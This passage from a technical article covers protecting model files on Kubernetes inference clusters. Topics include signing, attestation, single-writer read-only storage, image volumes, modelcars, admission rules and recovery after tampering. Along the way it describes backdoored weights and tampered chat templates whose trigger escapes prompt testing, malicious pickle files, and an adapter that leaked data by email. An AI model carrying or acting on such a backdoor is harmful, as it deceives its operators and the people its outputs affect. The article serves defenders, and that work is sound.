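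Fs-verity has practical limits on shared volumes. It works only on the ext4, f2fs and btrfs file systems, not on the network file systems that many servers can mount at once, so it better suits a cache on each node's own disk. The protection also doesn't carry over when someone copies a file or restores it from a backup. Because fs-verity computes its digest from a Merkle tree, the digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, and an operator can't compare it directly with the digests in a normal manifest.

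### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't show that the model was safe when the publisher signed it. Google (2025) states that its approach to signing assumes the training infrastructure wasn't compromised. If the training data contained a backdoor, the publisher signs the backdoor along with the rest of the model. NVIDIA advises scanning and reviewing files before signing them, because a signature proves only that the released files are the ones somebody signed.

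Tampering can also happen between training and signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again when it is published. A malicious insider who changes the weights in between would then have to explain why the two sets of digests differ. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so it relies on internal controls to protect them until then.

A thief with the publisher's key can sign anything. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders altered the software while the company was building it, and SolarWinds then signed the result with its own key. CoSAI gives this attack as an example of key theft, but it is a better example of tampering before signing. Short-lived certificates make a stolen key less useful, but they wouldn't have helped SolarWinds, and they don't help if a thief takes over the account that a developer uses to log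 in to Sigstore.

CoSAI also writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. This is true only if users verify the files they load, learn who the right signer is from a source other than the hub, and specify the version they want. Even then, a malicious hub could withhold an update.

A publisher's signature also can't verify weights that a company has converted or merged with an adapter, because the new files don't match the publisher's manifest. The company can verify the original, convert it on a trusted machine and sign the result, but anyone relying on the new signature must then trust that machine. Weights that a server receives from another server's GPU memory don't pass through a file, so checking the files on disk doesn't verify them.

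### Proving which model is running

The person who checks a model file can see the result, but a customer or auditor elsewhere has to take that person's word for it. An attestation is a signed statement meant for others. CoSAI divides attestations about models into three types: that a model has a certain digest, that it came from a certain process and inputs, or that it has a certain property, such as a test score. The signature ties the claim to the identity of whoever makes it. It doesn't make the claim true, but users can stop trusting that identity if the claim turns out to be false.

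Hardware can make a statement about a running machine more credible. In remote attestation, a security chip or the processor holds a key that ordinary software can't read. As the machine starts programs and opens files, it records their digests, and the hardware signs the record. An auditor compares the record with the expected digests. On Linux, IMA can record the digests of individual files, and it accepts fs-verity digests, so it doesn't have to hash 140 GB each time.

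Such a record shows that the machine opened the right file, but not that the right model answered a question. The server could have opened two models and used the other one, or someone could have changed the weights in memory afterwards, for example through vLLM's endpoint for updating them. To rule this out, the record also has to cover the server program and its settings, and the auditor has to know that the program allows neither. CoSAI says that combining model signing with confidential computing, which isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine, still needs work.

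Someone without access to the machine can only test the model's answers, for example by sending the same prompts to the suspect server and to a trusted copy and comparing the results. This can reveal a different model or heavily altered weights. An exact comparison is difficult because the same weights can give slightly different answers on different GPUs, and a legitimate conversion to lower precision also changes the answers. A test strict enough to detect a small edit would therefore also flag servers whose model files have not been tampered with.

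Backdoors are the worst case for testing a model with prompts. Fogel and colleagues' tampered templates barely changed a model's accuracy when the trigger was absent. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a tester who sends 1,000 ordinary prompts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the hidden behaviour. Checking the template's digest would reveal the edit immediately.

An operator who controls the server can get most of the benefit with much less effort by having each server log the digest of the manifest it verified every time it loads a model. If the servers send these records to another machine, where they can't edit them, an investigator can later find out which replica loaded which files, and when. However, a server that verifies files on a writable shared volume may record the approved digest and then load something else if the files change after the check.

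## How can model storage be set up to limit the damage?

An operator can prevent much of the tampering with stored models by letting only one trusted job write the files and giving every server read-only access. In NVIDIA's Dynamo example, by contrast, a job downloads the "main" branch to a shared volume claim, and every worker mounts that claim with write access.

### Rebuilding the shared claim

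Seven changes make the Dynamo deployment much harder to attack:

1. **Pin the revision.** The job downloads a specific commit and installs fixed versions of its download tools. A malicious commit published next month then has no effect. The pin doesn't help if the chosen commit was already bad, or if someone changes the files after the download.
2. **Allow one writer.** Only the download job gets a writable mount, in a namespace where few people can create pods. Notebooks and training jobs save their models elsewhere, so a malicious package in a notebook can't replace a production model. Whoever controls the download job or the storage still can.
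3. **Mount read-only for all readers.** An intruder who takes over one worker can't change the weights that the others load. The workers still receive anything the writer puts there.
4. **Turn off polling and on-demand loading.** A planted file then has to wait for a restart, which gives the operator time to find it but doesn't remove it.
5. **Keep compile caches private.** Each worker gets its own temporary volume, so an intruder can't pass compiled code to the others. The altered cache survives if only the container restarts, so the operator has to delete the whole pod.
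6. **Run without root.** Code in a malicious model then has a harder time taking over the node. It can still read whatever the server's account can read.
7. **Restrict outgoing traffic.** Malicious code can't send stolen data to an arbitrary address or download more tools. A model that gives false answers is unaffected.

NVIDIA's agent for its Cloud Functions service already uses one writer and many readers. If several workloads request the same model at once, a lock called a lease selects one request as the writer. The download job runs in its own namespace, and NVIDIA gives each workload's namespace a separate read-only claim to the same data. When the cache is on a Samba file server, the readers also log in with read-only credentials. These credentials are a stronger protection than a read-only flag in the pod's settings, because the server can refuse a write even if somebody forgets the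 flag.

If the download job fails, the agent starts the workload without the cache. A server could then fetch the model directly from a public hub, bypassing the pinned revision. Blocking the servers' internet access prevents this. Only the download job needs to reach the hub, because the servers read the model from the volume.

For vLLM, Red Hat recommends naming the approved adapters in the start command. Its example loads one from a folder called "approved-v1.2.3". Anyone who can write to that folder can change its contents without changing its name, so the adapter isn't pinned by digest, as a comment in the example claims. Red Hat's example network policy covers only incoming connections, so the operator has to write a separate rule for outgoing ones. Even a strict rule has to allow the services that a model's tools use, and the laboratory adapter that leaked data by email would have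 used one of them.

Serving software increasingly includes some of these restrictions. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) reports that KServe's language model services now use Kubernetes' restricted security profile by default, which prevents containers from running as root. KServe also blocks the variable PYTHONPATH, which could otherwise make a server import Python packages from the model volume. Kubernetes (2026) declared user namespaces stable in version 1.36. These map the root user inside a container to an ordinary user on the node, so a process that escapes the container has no administrator rights there.

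### How an image volume works

After all seven changes, the model is still on a shared disk that somebody can write to. An image volume removes that disk. Each node instead fetches the model from a registry, and the deployment file can specify exactly which contents to fetch.

Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), the design document for the feature, sets out the process:

1. The operator lists the model in the pod's settings as a volume, with its address in the registry.
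2. The kubelet, Kubernetes' agent on each node, asks the container runtime (the program that runs containers) to fetch the model. It uses the same registry credentials as for container images.
3. The runtime unpacks the model's layers and merges them into one folder. If two layers contain a file with the same name, the file from the later layer replaces the other.
4. The runtime mounts that folder in the container, read-only.

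Kubernetes mounts image volumes read-only for security reasons and has no option to make them writable. Adding one would require a new design proposal. A server that runs an attacker's code therefore can't use its image volume to change the model for other pods on the node. With a volume claim, by contrast, each pod's settings determine whether the pod can write.

The status command may confuse an operator who is checking whether a volume is read-only. In the sample output in the documentation for OKD, the community edition of Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, the command labels two image volumes "(rw)", for read and write. Trying to create a file in the mounted folder is a better test.

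If a volume's address includes a digest of its contents, changing even one weight requires a different address. An intruder who can push to the registry can add a new model but can't make the old address point to it. In the fraud-detection example, adding a folder 8 would no longer have any effect. To switch models, somebody would have to edit the deployment file, where colleagues can review the change.

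An image volume referenced by tag loses most of this protection. Kubernetes' design presents moving tags as a convenience, because a user can get the newest contents by setting the pull policy to "Always" and restarting the pod. The node fetches the model once per pod, so a running pod keeps its version, but its replacement may get a different version.

The feature took about 20 months to become stable:

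| Version | Status | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.31, August 2024 | Alpha | Read-only mounts that also blocked running program files |
| 1.33, 2025 | Beta, off by default | Pods could mount a single subfolder |
| 1.35 | Beta, on by default | No separate switch needed |
| 1.36, April 2026 | Stable | On by default |

Kubernetes left the feature off in version 1.33 because some container runtimes didn't fully support it yet. (Qi and colleagues wrongly say it was on by default from that version.) In June 2025 the designers dropped the requirement to stop Linux from directly starting programs stored in the volume. This matters little for models, because the block didn't stop Python from reading a script or a pickle file.

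### What image volumes don't protect against

Mounting a model read-only does not protect against a file that was already malicious. DevOpsCube's *How to Mount OCI Image as Volume in Kubernetes Pods* packages a file called model.pkl in an image and loads it with joblib, a Python library that uses pickle. If an attacker had built that image and put malicious code in model.pkl, the code would run when the server started. The tutorial also refers to the image by the tag "1.0", which could later point to a different image.

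Another gap is that someone with administrator rights on a compromised node can edit the unpacked files behind the read-only mount. The design doesn't describe any check of those files after the download. Under the usual pull policy, later pods on that node would reuse the edited files, and the digest in the deployment file would still look correct.

The runtime also has to unpack archives that may come from an untrusted source. Kubernetes rates path traversal, in which unpacking an archive writes files outside the intended folder, as a high risk here and says runtimes should reuse their existing protections. Such protections can fail, as Docker's copy flaws show.

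An image volume protects only the files in it. Compile caches, separately loaded adapters, and weights copied from another server's GPU need their own protection.

### KServe's modelcars

Before Kubernetes had image volumes, KServe developed the modelcar, its own way to serve a model from a registry image. The name comes from "sidecar" containers, which run next to a main one. KServe's *Serving models with OCI images* explains that KServe starts the model's image as an extra container in the server's pod. This container creates a symbolic link on a small shared volume. The link leads through /proc, the folder where Linux lists running processes, into the extra container's file system. The server follows the link and reads the model without copying it.

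The link works only if the containers in the pod can see each other's processes. According to Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod*, a container can then see passwords in another container's environment variables and open its file system, and only ordinary file permissions limit this access. A malicious model that takes over the server may therefore be able to read the secrets of a logging container in the same pod.

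A modelcar also runs the model's image as a container. KServe starts the container with commands that create the link and keep the container running, and the programs those commands call come from the image. An attacker who built the image could replace those programs to run their own code, even if the weights are in safetensors. With an image volume, Kubernetes mounts the image's files without running any of them.

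In KServe's example, root owns the model files and the server runs as user 1010, so the server can't change them. KServe lets operators run both containers as root if their cluster needs it, but that would remove this protection. User 1010 owns the link to the model files, so a hijacked server with write access to the shared volume could point the link at other files, though only for its own pod.

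KServe (2024) declared modelcars stable in version 0.14, after fixing a problem that let the server start before the model was ready. The same announcement called image volumes the "optimal implementation". KServe now has a setting for image volumes, but it still uses modelcars by default for registry images, and Red Hat's *Storing models* still describes modelcars. An operator whose cluster runs Kubernetes 1.36 has little reason to choose modelcars over image volumes.

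### What the safer design costs

Image volumes store one copy of the model on each node, which the node's pods share, so they need more disk space than a shared volume but less than a private copy for each server. For a 140 GB model and 20 servers on five nodes, a shared volume needs 140 GB, image volumes 700 GB and private copies 2.8 TB. A runtime that keeps both the compressed download and the unpacked files needs more. According to Qi and colleagues, the runtime CRI-O avoids decompression at mount time by storing layers uncompressed, while containerd still has work to do on large layers. Some registries also limit layer size, so very large weight files may have to be split before upload.

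Start-up time depends on whether the node already has the model. A 140 GB model takes at least 112 seconds to download over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If five new nodes share that connection to the registry, they need more than nine minutes. A user has asked Red Hat for a way to fetch models in advance, in *Speed up AI model-loading by having a pre-download mechanism for OCI volumes*, and Red Hat lists the request as unresolved. Qi and colleagues describe a solution outside Kubernetes, in which the Harbor registry triggers a download to chosen nodes, which then share pieces of the model with one another.

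Updates also become slower. With polling, 20 servers can switch to a new model soon after somebody copies it to the volume. With a digest in the deployment file, Kubernetes has to replace the pods. If it replaces two at a time and each pod takes four minutes to load the model, the update takes 40 minutes. Rolling back takes about as long, but the operator knows exactly which files will be restored.

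The design is least convenient for servers with many adapters. Kubernetes' designers didn't intend a pod to mount thousands of images. A company with 200 adapters could pack them into one image, but changing a single adapter would then require a new digest and new pods. The company might prefer several smaller groups of servers, each with fewer adapters, though this would use more GPU memory for copies of the base model. Reinforcement learning systems that replace an adapter every few minutes can't use this design, and need an isolated network and a trusted training job instead.

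### When a shared volume is still reasonable

Shared file systems remain attractive because ordinary programs can use them without changes. They hold one copy of each model, work on older clusters and don't require a registry that can handle terabytes. For a very large model on many nodes, they can save substantial storage and start-up time.

A shared volume is a sound choice if only one job can write to it and the storage system itself enforces that limit. The job should put each model version in a new folder that it never overwrites, and record the approved digests somewhere it can't later edit them. All readers should belong to teams that are allowed to see each other's models. NVIDIA's Cloud Functions design meets the first condition when it uses Samba. The Dynamo example, as published, meets none of them.

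For a small team, the extra separation may achieve little. If the same three people can write to the volume, edit the deployment files and administer the cluster, an intruder with one of their accounts can change the model in any of these ways. Read-only mounts are still worthwhile because they take almost no effort to set up and limit the damage a hijacked server can do.

### Approving a model before it reaches production

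Read-only storage preserves whatever an operator puts in it, so choosing which models to put there matters more. A safe process downloads the pinned commit to a separate area, scans it, rejects file types the company doesn't use and tests the model's behaviour. For adapters, Red Hat suggests test prompts that should not lead to any tool calls and prompts with confidential-looking content. A second person then approves the digest, and an automated job copies exactly the approved files to production. Rebuilding or converting the model after approval would produce files that nobody has tested.

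Harbor can let some accounts upload and others only download. Qi and colleagues suggest upload rights for engineers and download rights for servers. In a production registry, this would let engineers skip the approval. It is safer to let them upload to a test area and give only the promotion job upload rights in production.

Admission rules make sure that deployments follow the process. Kubernetes applies them when somebody asks it to create a pod, before the pod starts. For model servers, useful rules would reject:

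- an image volume whose address has no digest
- a writable mount of a model claim, except for the approved download job
- a hostPath mount, which gives access to the node's own disk
- the vLLM variable that allows adapters to be loaded at runtime

Rules written before image volumes existed may check only the images that containers start from. Kubernetes' designers warn that unless operators update these rules, a pod could mount an unapproved model as a volume. A rule that only requires a digest in the address could still admit an intruder's model, since that model has a digest too. To be effective, the rule also needs to check the digest against an approved list or verify a signature.

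Since Kubernetes 1.36, administrators can also use stable built-in policies to change a request instead of rejecting it, without running a separate service. Such a policy could add a missing read-only flag. It couldn't choose the right digest for a tag, so it's better to reject requests that give only a tag.

Red Hat's example rule against the vLLM variable blocks deployment only in namespaces with a certain label. A similar rule for whole groups of clusters starts in "inform" mode, which reports violations without correcting them. Operators need to check a rule's scope and mode before relying on it.

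Logs should cover writes as well as loads. Harbor records every upload, download and deletion. Buckets and network file shares may need extra settings before they record who changed a file. These logs, like the servers' records of what they loaded, belong on another system.

### Recovering from a suspected change

Restarting the servers is a natural first reaction, but it can make matters worse. It deletes temporary volumes that hold evidence, and a server that restarts may load the altered file for the first time. A more careful recovery goes in this order:

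1. **Stop the spread.** Remove write access to the storage, block the servers' outgoing traffic and pause automatic scaling.
2. **Save the evidence.** Take a snapshot of the volume, copy the pods' temporary files and keep the logs.
3. **Find the altered files.** Compare every file with the approved digests, including configurations, tokenizers, templates and adapters. Look for extra files too.
4. **Build new storage.** Fill an empty volume from an approved source outside the intruder's reach. Copying clean files over the old volume can leave planted files behind.
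5. **Discard the caches.** Delete compile caches, model caches on each node and unpacked images. If malicious code may have gained control of a node, replace the node.
6. **Replace the credentials.** Start with the keys that allow writing to storage or the registry. If the file could run code, also replace every password, access token and cluster credential that the server could read.
7. **Restart from the clean files.** If servers copy weights from one another, stop all of them before starting the first new one.

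According to KServe, its node caches can always be rebuilt from the model's permanent store, so they are safe to delete if that store is clean. Backups also need to be checked against approved digests.

The operator also has to review what the servers did while they ran the altered model, because restoring a clean copy won't correct a loan decision the altered model made or recall an email it sent.

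### What official guidance covers

Public guidance on stored models is mostly general. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), the US National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies in four other countries advise operators to check the origin and integrity of each artifact with signatures and checksums. They also recommend keeping models and configurations under version control with limited access, and storing the hashes of each release in a protected place. This advice applies after a model has been downloaded. The agencies recommend isolating the storage that holds the weights too, though mainly to prevent theft.

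The US standards agency NIST, in its secure development practices for generative AI (*SP 800-218A*, July 2024), asks organisations to protect weights and configuration settings from unauthorised changes and to verify models from elsewhere before using them. The security non-profit OWASP lists tampered models and LoRA adapters among the supply-chain risks in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, and recommends using trustworthy sources and checking signatures and file hashes.

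None of the three documents gives settings for applying these principles to a volume that several servers share. An operator has to work out from the Kubernetes and serving system manuals how to set up a single writer and read-only mounts, and how to handle compile caches.

### Controls against attacks

In this table, "yes" means a control stops the attack if the operator sets it up correctly. "Partly" means it delays the attack, limits the damage or catches only some cases. No single control fully stops the attacks in the last four columns.

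| Control | New commit on the hub | Another pod overwrites the model | Hijacked server alters what others load | Approved file runs code | Approved weights hide a backdoor | Compromised node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinned revision | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| One writer, read-only for all others | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Automatic loading off | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
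| Private compile caches | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| No root | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Image volume with a digest | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Digest check on a private copy | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Scans and tests before approval | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
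| Admission rules | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
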